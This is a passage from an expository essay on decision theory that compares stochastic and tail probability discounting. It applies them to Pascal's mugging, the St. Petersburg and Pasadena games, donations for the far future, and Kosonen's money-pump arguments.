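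1. Whenever X yields u or less, Y yields u + d or less. So P(Y ≤ u + d) is at least P(X ≤ u).
2. Take u = q(r) for X. By definition P(X ≤ u) is at least r, so P(Y ≤ u + d) is at least r as well.
3. At position r, therefore, Y's utility is at most d above X's.
4. This holds at every position between t and 1 − t, so the average for Y is at most d above the average for X.
5. Exchanging X and Y shows that it is also at most d below.

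The stochastic score has the same property. If every payoff moves by at most d, the last level that counts also moves by at most d, so each payoff still moves by at most d after the agent replaces the extreme ones. Merging neighbouring payoffs into bins was meant to provide this stability, but it failed at the edges of the bins.

The two rules still assign the gamble different values. Given a choice between the gamble and a sure $10,000, a stochastic discounter takes the gamble and a tail discounter takes the money. Tail discounting gives the chance of winning only about a third of its ordinary weight, even though that chance is above the threshold.

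### The St. Petersburg game

Suppose an agent uses a probability threshold of 1/1024 to value the St. Petersburg game, which pays $2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. This threshold equals the probability that the game ends on exactly the tenth toss.

| Rule | What the agent counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Prizes up to $1,024, rescaled | about $10.01 |
| Stochastic discounting | Every prize, with those above $2,048 counted as $2,048 | $12 |
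| Tail discounting | Prizes up to $1,024, less a small part of the chance of $2 | about $10.02 |

A naive discounter keeps the first ten prizes. Each adds a dollar to the expected value, and their total probability is 1,023/1,024, so the game is worth 10 × 1,024/1,023 dollars.

A stochastic discounter keeps one more level, because the chance of winning at least $2,048 is exactly 1/1024. The first ten prizes contribute $10. The game lasts longer than ten tosses with probability 1/1024, and she counts every longer game as a win of $2,048, which adds $2.

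Tail discounting removes the top 1/1,024 of the probability, which covers all the prizes from $2,048 upwards, and the bottom 1/1,024, which is part of the chance of winning $2. The score is then (10 − 2/1,024)/(1 − 2/1,024), or about 10.02.

Naive discounting gives almost the same answer as tail discounting here, but its answer changes with the description. If the agent also records one toss of an irrelevant coin, each prize splits into two outcomes, each half as likely. She then drops the $1,024 prize, and the game is worth about $9.02. If she records nine irrelevant tosses, she keeps only the $2 prize, and if she records ten, she drops every prize. The stochastic and tail scores stay at $12 and $10.02 however many tosses she records.

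Lowering the threshold raises these values slowly. At a threshold of 1/2⁵⁰, close to the one Monton suggests, the game is worth $52 under stochastic discounting and about $50 under tail discounting.

The finite scores also help compare the St. Petersburg game with the Petrograd game, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss and which is due to the philosopher Mark Colyvan. Petrograd always pays one unit more, so it is presumably better, but both games have infinite expected utility. Stochastic discounting gives Petrograd a score of 13 and St. Petersburg 12, and tail discounting gives them about 11.02 and 10.02, so both rules rank Petrograd higher without using their tiebreakers.

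### What happens at the threshold

The clearest difference between the rules appears in a gamble with a single prize. Suppose that an agent has a chance p of winning M and otherwise gets nothing. Her stochastic score is 0 if p is below t and pM if p is at least t, so it jumps from 0 to tM at the threshold. The tail score is 0 up to the threshold and then rises continuously as

(p − t)M/(1 − 2t),

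until p reaches 1 − t. From there on it is M. With t at 0.01 and a prize of $1,000,000:

| Chance of winning | Expected value | Stochastic score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0099 | $9,900 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 0.0101 | $10,100 | $10,100 | about $102 |
| 0.02 | $20,000 | $20,000 | about $10,204 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

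The last row shows a drawback of trimming both ends of the distribution. A tail discounter treats a 0.99 chance of the prize as a certainty, so she would give up a sure $1,000,000 for a 0.99 chance of $1,000,001. A stochastic discounter wouldn't make this trade, because getting nothing isn't a loss on her scale.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that discounters can be exploited because they violate Continuity and Independence. The Continuity argument uses the jump in the stochastic score at the cutoff. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that has a 0.99999 chance of turning into a second ticket, which in turn has a 0.01 chance of winning $1,000,000. Her overall chance of winning is just under 0.01, so the ticket she holds scores nothing, and she would pay almost $10,000 to swap it for the second ticket. An exploiter who sells her the swap keeps the payment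 and has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having to give her anything she wouldn't have got anyway. Kosonen considers this less worrying than the exploitation based on Independence, because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance of winning.

Kosonen's thesis lists tail discounting among the rules that violate Continuity in this way. But under her exact statement of the rule, a chance of exactly t also counts as zero, so a tail discounter would pay only about ten cents to raise the chance of winning from 0.01 to 0.0100001.

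Kosonen also discusses a partial remedy she calls Regressive Discounting, in which the agent reduces probabilities just above the threshold, but not to zero. Tail discounting already does something like this. With t at 0.01, it gives a 0.011 chance of a prize a weight of only about 0.001. Kosonen objects that a larger prize can make up for a reduced weight. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection to tail discounting with a threshold of 0.00001. If utility has no upper limit, then for any sure payoff, a 0.000011 chance of some larger finite payoff is still better. The larger payoff must be about a million times as good as the sure one, compared with about 91,000 times on stochastic discounting, but a mugger can promise either. They see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes all and only the objectionable long shots, though they allow that a vague threshold might help.

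No payoff is large enough to make up for a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity. If the threshold is 0.01, a 0.00999 chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives scores zero and a 0.01001 chance of saving one life scores more than zero, so the agent chooses the chance of saving one life. Under tail discounting the score rises gradually from zero, but any positive score wins this comparison. Both stochastic and tail discounting therefore have this problem, and neither can avoid it without giving some weight to probabilities below the threshold.

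### Why the rules need a tiebreaker

Without a tiebreaker, both rules would be indifferent between A and B, and between nothing and a very small chance of a million dollars, even though one option in each pair dominates the other. With the tiebreaker, both rules satisfy stochastic dominance as long as expected utilities are finite. If Y dominates X, Y's utility is at least as high as X's at every position in the ordering, so Y's score can't be lower. If the scores are equal, Y still has the higher expected utility. Both rules therefore also satisfy statewise dominance when the better option's advantage has a positive probability.

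Beckstead and Thomas state their tiebreaker differently from Kosonen. They compare the expected values of the extreme payoffs alone. The two versions agree if the agent removes exactly t from each end, because then

EU(X) = (1 − 2t) × T(X) + 2t × (the average of the removed parts).

When two options have equal tail scores, the one with the higher expected utility must be the one with the better tails.

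The tiebreaker leads to a violation of Continuity. Suppose that t is 0.01 and that two gambles each pay $10 with probability 0.5. They differ only in an event with probability 0.005, when one pays $1,000 and the other $999. Otherwise they pay nothing. Their scores are equal, so the tiebreaker makes the agent prefer the gamble with the $1,000 prize. But if she mixes that gamble with any extra chance of getting nothing, however small, its chance of paying at least $10 falls. Its score then falls too, and she prefers the $999 gamble. Continuity requires some such mixture to remain better than the $999 gamble. Kosonen uses a case of this kind to argue that a rule that ignores improbable outcomes must violate either Continuity or statewise dominance. The tail score varies continuously with the probabilities when there are finitely many payoffs, so the tiebreaker causes the violation here. Dropping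 it would restore Continuity but violate statewise dominance.

When options tie exactly, the tiny probabilities that the cutoff was meant to exclude can also decide the choice. Suppose an agent must choose between a 0.009 chance of saving 1,000 lives and a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives. With t at 0.01, both options score zero. Their expected values are 9 lives and ten billion lives, so the agent breaks the tie by choosing the second option, which almost certainly saves nobody. If the first option also saved one life for certain, there would be no tie and the agent would choose it.

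Two options tie on the stochastic score whenever all their gains and losses are below the probability threshold. Such ties may be common for someone whose actions have only a remote chance of affecting anything large, which would weaken the defence that exact ties are rare. A rule that gives each option a fixed score and then breaks ties by a fixed number avoids cycles, one of the two faults in Cibinel's dilemma. It still has the other fault, because it gives fanatical verdicts both in ties and just above the threshold.

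Kosonen suggests in a footnote that a discounter could use several thresholds, with higher ranges of probability taking priority over lower ones. For example, the discounter could compare scores at a threshold of 0.01 and, if they tie, compare them again at one in a million. The 0.009 chance of saving 1,000 lives would then count in the second comparison, but the chance of one in 10²⁰ still wouldn't.

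### Ties between infinite or undefined expectations

The tiebreaker can also fail to give a sensible answer. Suppose a second St. Petersburg game pays the same prizes up to toss 11 and a dollar more on every later toss. If t is 1/1024, both games are worth $12 under stochastic discounting and about $10.02 under tail discounting. The second game dominates the first, but both have infinite expected utility, so the tiebreaker ranks them equally. Comparing only the extreme payoffs doesn't help, because their average is infinite too.

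The agent could instead calculate the expected difference between the games, toss by toss. If the same coin settles both games, the second is better by 1/2,048 of a dollar on average. If each game has its own coin, there is no such difference, and the answer again depends on how the games' outcomes are matched. She could also add stochastic dominance as a final test, which would rank the second game higher whether or not the games shared a coin. But that test leaves many pairs unranked. For example, if the second game paid a dollar less on toss 12 and a dollar more from toss 13 onwards, neither game would dominate the other.

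In some games, the expected utility depends on the order in which the agent adds up the outcomes. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If this first happens on toss n, the player wins $2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The contributions to the expected value are therefore 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69. If the agent instead alternates one gain with two losses, they come to about 0.35. For any other total, there is an order that produces it.

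Kosonen reports that Smith defended discounting partly because it gives the Pasadena game a single value. Both rules do this. With t at 1/1024, the stochastic score is about 0.65 and the tail score about 0.70, whatever order the agent lists the outcomes in. But suppose a stochastic discounter can choose between the game and a sure payment equal to its score. The options tie, so she compares their expected utilities. If she adds up the game's outcomes in the order of the tosses, she gets 0.69 and prefers the game to the sure 0.65. If she lists two losses for every gain, she gets 0.35 and prefers the sure payment. Her choice therefore still depends on the order of the outcomes, even though the game's score does not.

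Using several thresholds avoids this, because the score at each threshold is the same under every description. It also distinguishes the two St. Petersburg games, since at a threshold of 1/8,192 the extra dollars count and the second game scores higher. But if the agent stops at a lowest threshold, she is still indifferent between games that differ only in events less probable than that threshold, even if one game dominates the other.

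## Does it matter whether a rule counts total value or only the change an act makes?

Splitting outcomes more finely doesn't change a stochastic or tail score, but the agent still has to decide how much each outcome includes. In a bet, an outcome could be the $10 she would win, or everything she would own after winning it. An altruist could count the lives her donation would save, or the value of the whole world with those lives in it. This decision can change which option is best under a rule with a probability cutoff, but it makes no difference in expected utility theory, because whatever the agent can't affect adds the same amount to every option's expected total.

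### Totals, changes and differences

Kosonen distinguishes three versions of stochastic discounting:

- Absolutist. The agent applies the rule to the total value that each option might leave her with. Its zero point is an objectively neutral total.
- Baseline. For each state, the agent works out how much an option would change things compared with doing nothing. She then applies the rule to those gains and losses.
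- Pairwise. The agent takes two options and works out the difference between them in each state. She ignores the largest differences if the chance of a difference at least that large is below t.

Tail discounting has matching versions, which trim the extreme totals, the extreme changes from doing nothing, or the extreme differences between two options.

In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 0.02. The agent chooses between a sure $1 and a gamble that has a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. The agent has either no savings or $2,000.

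| Version | Savings | Gamble | Sure $1 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist stochastic | none | 9.90 | 1 | Gamble |
| Absolutist stochastic | $2,000 | 1,999.90 | 2,001 | Sure $1 |
| Baseline stochastic | either | 9.90 | 1 | Gamble |
| Tail, on totals | none | 10 | 1 | Gamble |
| Tail, on totals | $2,000 | 2,010 | 2,001 | Gamble |

Without savings, the loss would leave her below zero, and its probability is too low to count. With $2,000 in savings, she ends up with at least $1,000. The absolutist version therefore starts from a certain $1,000 and adds a 0.99 chance of $1,010 more, which brings the loss back into the calculation. The tail score doesn't have this problem, because adding $2,000 to every result adds exactly $2,000 to the score.

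Under the absolutist version, two people with the same threshold can disagree about the same gamble because one has more savings. The preference switches at savings of $890, and the richer person turns the gamble down, although she can better afford the loss. Kosonen objects that under the absolutist version, a tiny chance of a huge loss sometimes determines what the agent does, so this version fits the motive for having a cutoff less well than the baseline version does.

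The baseline version has a different weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. For example, with t still at 0.02, a shop might offer the agent either of the two tickets from the earlier cycle for free. The first pays $1,000 if a random number from 1 to 100 is 1 or 2. The second pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 on every other number. If doing nothing means leaving with neither ticket, the first scores $20 and the second scores $1.

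Suppose instead that the shop hands her the two-number ticket and offers to exchange it, so that doing nothing means keeping that ticket. The exchange would cost her $999 on number 2, which is too improbable to count, and gain her $1 on each of 98 numbers. It scores 98 cents, so she accepts. Yet each ticket would leave her with the same money on every number as in the first case. A stochastic discounter who counts totals chooses the two-number ticket in both cases.

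### A chance of Heaven

Savings are a fixed amount, but much of what an agent cares about is uncertain. Kosonen considers someone who gives herself a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven. Suppose that her threshold is 0.01, that she gives Heaven a probability of 0.05, and that it would bring her a finite number of happy days, far more than a thousand quadrillion. Pascal's mugger then offers her a one in ten quadrillion chance of a thousand quadrillion more happy days in exchange for one happy day.

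The prospect of Heaven gives her a chance of at least 0.05 of a total that large, so she counts every level up to there, and the mugger's tiny probability adds to a chance that already counts. Without that prospect, her chance of such a total would be negligible and she would refuse. Paying him adds about 95 happy days to her absolutist stochastic score and takes away one. (The full expected gain is 100 days, but if she reaches Heaven as well, the extra days lie above the last level that counts.) The tail score, if she applies it to totals, rises by about 97 days before that loss, so she pays under both rules.

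Under the baseline version she refuses, because she has the same chance of Heaven whether or not she pays. Paying would make a large difference only if the mugger were honest, and she ignores that possibility. Kosonen remarks that on the absolutist version someone with such hopes would rarely, if ever, discount small probabilities.

### An unrelated lottery

The baseline version looks better in both of these cases, but it has a drawback. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues for fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. He argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must let remote events that the choice can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt, change how options rank. According to Kosonen, his result is that a view that rejects fanaticism must violate either stochastic dominance or Separability, the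 principle that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what happens in parts of the world that neither option affects.

To see the conflict, suppose the threshold is 0.02 and an agent chooses between a sure $1 and a long shot that pays $101 if a number drawn at random from 1 to 100 is 1. Whichever she chooses, she also keeps a ticket that pays the number drawn in dollars.

With the sure dollar, her final total is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 2 to 101. With the long shot, her total is $102 if number 1 comes up, and the other numbers give totals of $2 to $100. The two lists of totals are the same except that the long shot has $102 where the sure dollar has $101. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance.

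| Version | Without the ticket | With the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutist stochastic | Sure $1 | Long shot |
| Tail, on totals | Sure $1 | Long shot |
| Baseline, stochastic or tail | Sure $1 | Sure $1 |
| Pairwise, stochastic or tail | Sure $1 | Sure $1 |

An agent who counts totals changes her mind because of a ticket that neither option affects, so she violates Separability. The two scores tie, and the tiebreaker favours the long shot. An agent who counts changes or differences ignores the $101 in both cases, so when she holds the ticket she chooses a stochastically dominated option.

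The conflict doesn't depend on using one number for both the ticket and the long shot. Suppose the background is an independent lottery over every whole number of dollars, positive or negative, in which each step away from zero makes an amount 0.5% less likely. A 0.01 chance of $139 then stochastically dominates a sure $1. For any level of wealth, the sure dollar raises the total to that level only if the background falls exactly $1 short. The long shot has a 0.01 chance of doing so if the background falls short by any amount from $1 to $139, and those shortfalls are together more than a hundred times as probable as a shortfall of exactly $1. The same result holds for a lower probability if the background is wider and the prize larger. At Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a prize of about $14,000 is enough.

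If an altruist counts the value of the whole world, her uncertainty about history can have the same effect as the ticket. She might then have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding where to donate. Kosonen traces a similar objection to Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit, against the view that the best population is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the Egyptians were.

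The absolutist stochastic version is affected even by a past she is certain about. Learning that history went better than she thought has the same effect as the $2,000 in savings, because it raises the total enough for a possible loss to count. Leaving the past out of the total doesn't solve the problem, since value in distant places has the same effect.

Separability is disputed, however. Kosonen reports a proof by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that it is inconsistent with stochastic dominance if enough benefit far away can always make up for harm nearby, and vice versa, though the two principles are compatible if prospects have only finitely many outcomes. An absolutist can therefore reply that people who don't use a cutoff must also give up one of the two principles. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends his argument against Russell and another critic, Zachary Goodsell.

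Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, of which tail discounting is an extreme form, faces a related problem. Much of its appeal comes from the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people's caution conflicts with expected utility theory. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, distinguish small-world problems, which include only what is at stake in the gamble, from grand-world problems, which include everything the agent cares about. They argue that Buchak's theory is inherently a grand-world theory, but that in one natural grand-world version of the Allais gambles, her model is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. Buchak (2017) responds in *Replies to Commentators*. A tail discounter must also choose between small-world and grand-world descriptions, since the rule's appeal also comes from simple gambles described on their own.

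### Small probabilities and small differences in probability

Tarsney thinks a rule should count total value, because we should care about how things turn out and not about how much of it is our doing. He also points out that real long shots rarely involve a choice between certainty and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate already has a moderate chance of winning, and the vote raises it slightly. Since neither winning nor losing is improbable, a rule that discounts improbable totals would not discount either outcome.

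He argues that, for small shifts of this kind, tail discounting is just as fanatical as maximizing expected value, and it is in fact slightly more so. Suppose t is 0.01 and an act moves a small probability from extinction to survival, with both outcomes well inside the part of the distribution that the agent keeps. This shift counts for about 2% more than in expected utility theory, because she divides by the 0.98 that remains. A sure improvement counts the same in both theories.

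Someone who wanted to ignore long shots in general would also have to ignore small changes in probability, whatever the starting probability. Tarsney shows that this leads to a cycle. In a version with a threshold of 0.02, an agent will receive $101 whichever number from 1 to 100 comes up. Someone offers to add $1 to the payment for every number and take $101 off the payment for number 1. This gives her a 0.99 chance of being $1 better off and a 0.01 chance of being $100 worse off. If she ignores the possible loss, she accepts.

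The next offer adds $1 to the payoff on every number and takes $101 off the payoff on number 2, and each later offer does the same with the next number. After a hundred offers, every number has gained $100 and lost $101, so she has swapped a sure $101 for a sure $100. A pairwise discounter accepts every offer, as does a baseline discounter who treats her current holding as the status quo. A tail discounter who counts totals accepts the first two offers and refuses the third.

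Tarsney also describes a rule called quantile discounting. The agent orders each option's results from worst to best, compares the two options position by position, and ignores one option's advantages if they take up a small enough share of the positions. This rule uses only the probabilities of totals, so it doesn't depend on how anyone splits the outcomes, but the agent still accepts all hundred offers. The agent's preferences can also form a cycle, though with a threshold of one in 10¹⁵, the cycle would need at least 10¹⁵ steps. He grants that this makes the problem less serious but still thinks it is a serious one. He recommends that people who dislike fanaticism leave some options unranked.

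### One donor and the far future

The choice of version affects the argument that we should give priority to the far future. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. No reasonable threshold excludes a probability that high, but many would exclude one donor's chance of preventing such a catastrophe.

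Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000, who could save about 2.5 lives by paying for antimalarial bednets. If she gives the money to pandemic prevention instead, she lowers the chance of human extinction by roughly 1 in 50 trillion. On a baseline version with Buffon's threshold, she ignores that difference and buys the bednets. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, she counts it. Giving the money to asteroid tracking would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 33 quadrillion, which is below both thresholds.

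If the donor applies tail discounting to totals, her threshold hardly matters. Kosonen argues that there is a non-negligible chance of a future worse than extinction, such as one with great suffering, and of a better one. Extinction therefore lies in the middle of the ordering from worst to best, where tail discounting ignores nothing, even if extinction itself is very improbable.

The donor must then estimate how much value survival would bring. She may have to leave out the largest futures, such as those in which people settle other planets, if they fall in the upper tail. Kosonen calculates that pandemic prevention still does better than bednets if humanity can expect about 900,000 more years on Earth, a little less than the average hominin species' lifespan of about a million years. But one estimate based on natural extinction risks puts humanity's expected future at at least 87,000 years.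 If it were only 87,000 years, donating to pandemic prevention would save only about a quarter of a life in expectation, and she should buy bednets instead.

*In Defense of Timidity* is more sympathetic to the donor who ignores her own small chance. It argues that individuals may decline to prioritize the far future, but wealthy societies may not, because their contributions are large enough to pass the threshold. The paper adopts tail discounting but measures prospects by gains and losses, which is in effect the baseline version. If the donor measured total value instead, her small contribution would count too.

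### Counting everyone's chances together

If everyone ignores their own small chance of helping, they may all fail together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, and every operator ignores chances below Buffon's threshold. On the baseline version, each operator counts the certain cost of firing but ignores the chance of success, so nobody fires. If they all fired, the chance of stopping the asteroid would be over 99%.

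Kosonen suggests that to avoid this, a discounter must accept Collective Difference-Making, the principle that she should ask whether she and the other agents together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. This could mean setting her threshold low enough to prevent such failures, or reasoning as if she faced everyone's choices herself, one after another. The operators fire on either reading. The principle doesn't help Pascal's mugger, however many people he approaches, because he either has his powers or doesn't, so the chance that at least one of them gets the reward stays tiny.

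Kosonen uses this principle to argue that a cutoff gives no reason to neglect the far future. If the principle is plausible, donors should count their joint chance of preventing a catastrophe, which she thinks is above the cutoff. If it isn't, probability discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid and is implausible anyway.

The first half of that argument depends on the risk estimate. In her pandemic example, spending $250 billion removes 1% of a risk of about 1 in 22,000. That lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. The risk estimates she cites run as high as 1 in 50, and at that level the same spending would lower the chance by 1 in 5,000, which is above both. She allows that we may be unable to affect some risks even by acting together.

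The principle also brings back the dependence on remote facts that the baseline version avoided. An operator should fire if, and only if, enough others face the same choice, so what she ought to do may depend on agents in another galaxy. Limiting the group doesn't solve this. Kosonen describes many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system that will probably miss. If each planet considers only itself, none fires and all are lost, although at least one would probably have survived if they had all tried. But if the group includes everyone everywhere, its members may hardly ever be entitled to ignore a small probability.

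It is also unclear who belongs to the group (small children, animals and possible aliens are doubtful cases) and how similar their choices must be. Nobody knows how many such choices other agents face. An agent might give a tiny probability to there being countless others in her position. Ignoring that possibility looks right if she ignores it, because she then has few others to consider, but counting it looks equally right if she counts it, because she then has a great many.

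## Does a gamble get the same verdict when described in one step or in several?

The proof that splitting can't change a stochastic or tail score starts from a list of final results and their probabilities. But many gambles are described in stages, where one chance event determines whether the agent faces another, and she has to decide whether to multiply the probabilities together before applying the cutoff.

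The following gamble is invented for illustration and doesn't come from the literature. The threshold is 0.02. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands heads, she gets a ticket with a 0.03 chance of paying $1,000,000. Under tail discounting, which trims a probability of t from each end and averages the rest, she can value the gamble in three ways:

| How she describes it | Calculation | Value |
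|---|---|---|
| One gamble | A 0.015 chance of $1,000,000, all of it trimmed | $0 |
| Two gambles, discounted in turn | The ticket is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000/0.96, or $10,417, and she has an even chance of it | about $5,208 |
| One coin toss, with heads as a single outcome worth the ticket's expected value | An even chance of $30,000 | $15,000 |

Stochastic discounting gives $0 for the first description and $15,000 for the other two, because it gives full weight to the 0.03 chance once the agent considers the ticket by itself.

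Describing a gamble in stages can also lower its value. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 0.015 chance of winning $1,000,000 in one draw and, if it loses, the same chance in a second draw. The overall chance of winning is about 0.0298, so the ticket has a stochastic score of about $29,775. An agent who takes the draws one at a time ignores the chance of winning each one and values the ticket at nothing.

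### Why one step looks right

A defender of the cutoff should say that the one-step description is correct. The agent cares about what she ends up with, and the one-step description gives the chance of each final outcome.

She also needs this answer for the cutoff to exclude anything. Suppose Pascal's mugger offers to pay if a fair coin lands heads 54 times in a row. The chance of that is below one in ten quadrillion, but the chance of heads on each toss is ½. An agent who values the offer toss by toss therefore never encounters a probability below her threshold, and she gives the offer its full expected value.

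Kosonen gives a similar case, Discounter's Ruin, with a threshold just below 0.01. Someone offers an agent a 0.01 chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If she wins, he offers a 0.01 chance of $10,000 with a loss of $10 otherwise, then a 0.01 chance of $10 million with a loss of $10,000 otherwise, and so on. If she looks at one offer at a time, she counts every 0.01 chance and accepts every offer. With ten offers, her chance of winning all of them is one in 10²⁰.

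Still, the one-step answer needs an argument. It assumes what decision theorists call the reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is equivalent to the single gamble with the same final chances. In expected utility theory the two calculations always agree, because 0.5 × (0.03 × 1,000,000) equals (0.5 × 0.03) × 1,000,000. A discounter has to choose between them, and there is a reason to calculate in stages. If the coin lands heads, she will hold a ticket that her own rule values at $10,417, so it is odd to say that an even chance of getting that ticket is worth nothing.

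### The order reverses

The oddity affects choices. Suppose the agent can have a sure $5,000 instead of the ticket if the coin lands heads. Once it has landed heads, she prefers the ticket. Before the toss, she prefers the money, because an even chance of $5,000 scores 2,500 and an even chance of the ticket scores 0.

This violates Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. It requires that if X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z is better than one that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z. Here X is the ticket, Y is the $5,000 and Z is nothing. Valuing the gamble in stages keeps the ranking, since half of 10,417 is more than half of 5,000. Valuing it in one step reverses the ranking, because a half chance of the ticket puts the chance of the million below the threshold.

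A defender might not mind this reversal. Kosonen has a case that is harder to accept. A sure nothing is clearly better than an even gamble between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000, and both rules agree. Now mix each of them with a 0.98 chance of $1. Using a random number from 1 to 100, the mixtures are:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3–100 | Stochastic score, t = 0.02 | Tail score, t = 0.01 |
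|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mixture | $0 | $0 | $1 | 0.98 | about 0.99 |
| Risky mixture | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Both rules now favour the mixture that contains the even gamble. Neither score includes the size of the loss, so the agent would make the same choice if number 1 cost her a trillion dollars.

The thresholds differ because the two rules treat a probability exactly at the threshold differently. With t at 0.01, stochastic discounting would count the 0.01 chance of losing a million. With t at 0.02, tail discounting would remove the whole 0.02 chance of nothing from the safe mixture too, so the scores would tie and the tiebreaker would favour the safe mixture. But changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem for either rule, because the mixture can be changed too. For example, if the even gamble comes up with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02, tail discounting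 with t at 0.02 again ranks the risky mixture higher.

The risky mixture replaces a 0.02 chance of nothing with a 0.01 chance of winning a dollar and a 0.01 chance of losing a million. The agent counts the chance of winning a dollar because it adds to an already large chance of getting at least $1, but she ignores the chance of losing a million because that loss is alone at the bottom of the distribution. So she can't defend her choice by saying that she ignores anything with a probability of only 0.01.

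The agent's preference also depends on what the other 98 numbers pay. Kosonen considers a version in which she loses $1,000,000 if any of them comes up, instead of winning $1. A loss of that size is very likely, so she counts an extra 0.01 chance of it. Under stochastic discounting, getting nothing on numbers 1 and 2 scores −980,000 and the even gamble scores −990,000, so she again prefers getting nothing on those two numbers.

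### The money pump

Kosonen uses these preferences in a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have had for free. Its structure comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson.

The agent starts with the risky mixture. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to let her keep it with no further choices to make if she pays half a cent, whatever the result. If she refuses, someone draws the number and first announces only whether it is above 2. If it is, she gets her dollar. If it isn't, she faces the even gamble, and the exploiter offers to let her swap it for a payoff of zero, at no charge.

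She reasons by backward induction, a method also common in planning algorithms, which starts from the last choice and works back:

1. At the last choice, she would face an even gamble between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. She prefers nothing, so she would accept the swap.
2. Refusing the first offer therefore doesn't leave her with the risky mixture. It leaves her with the safe one, which has a stochastic score of 0.98.
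3. Paying the half cent leaves her with the risky mixture less the fee, which scores 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985.
4. She pays.

Under tail discounting the last two scores are about 0.99 and 0.995, so she pays under that rule too. The three plans open to her at the start turn out as follows:

| Plan | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay half a cent | −$1,000,000.005 | $0.995 | $0.995 |
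| Refuse, then keep the even gamble | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse, then swap it for nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If the agent refuses to pay the fee and keeps the even gamble, she ends up half a cent better off on every number than if she pays. Both rules satisfy statewise dominance when she makes a single choice, but here they lead her to a dominated plan. The fee also buys only the removal of her chance to swap. An expected utility maximizer would refuse the fee and later accept the swap, because that plan is worth 98 cents and each of the others has an expected loss of about $9,999.

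An agent who follows the baseline version from the previous section avoids the dominated plan if she treats the risky mixture as her status quo. Compared with holding that mixture, the safe one gives her a 0.01 chance of being a million dollars better off and a 0.01 chance of being a dollar worse off. With t at 0.02 she ignores both, the tiebreaker favours the safe mixture, and she keeps her half cent. But Kosonen points out that this depends on what she starts with. If she doesn't yet own the risky mixture and is offered it with the same two ways of taking it, she again chooses the dominated plan.

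### Sticking to a plan

The agent went wrong because she expected to abandon the plan that looked best to her at the start. An agent who follows a policy called resolute choice carries out the plan she has adopted as long as nothing unexpected happens. She would refuse to pay the fee, intending to keep the even gamble if she reached that point, and would then keep it.

This works tolerably well for the ticket. An agent who starts with an even chance of $5,000 would pay up to about $2,500 to avoid a later offer of the ticket, since she knows she would accept it. If she is resolute, she pays nothing, and when the coin lands heads she turns down the ticket and keeps her $5,000. Kosonen discusses a money pump of this form in general terms and grants that a discounter might accept that result.

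With the risky mixture, though, being resolute means refusing a free escape from an even gamble between winning a dollar and losing a million. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this. A defender can answer that resolute agents are supposed to do things that would look unreasonable outside the plan. Kosonen replies that this goes too far even for them, because the loss can be as large as we like and almost certain. Suppose nearly all of the 0.02 chance of drawing 1 or 2 is the chance of drawing 1, which brings the loss. With t at 0.02, a stochastic discounter still ignores the loss before the draw and prefers the risky mixture. If she then learns that the number is 1 or 2, sticking to her plan means accepting a nearly certain catastrophe when she could walk away without losing anything.

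People who reject Independence because of the Allais paradox can also appeal to resolute choice when someone tries to exploit them. Kosonen argues that discounters can't use this defence, because their plans commit them to much worse choices.

### Other ways out

Under myopic choice, the agent instead picks whatever looks best now and ignores what she will do later. She refuses to pay the fee, because she thinks she is keeping the risky mixture, and then swaps the even gamble for a payoff of zero, so no one exploits her. But Kosonen shows that she loses money if the exploiter reverses the pump. The agent now starts with the safe mixture and pays a small fee for the risky one. If the number is 1 or 2, she pays another fee to make the same swap as before. She ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fees. Backward induction would have prevented this, because she would have seen that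 the trade led back to where she began.

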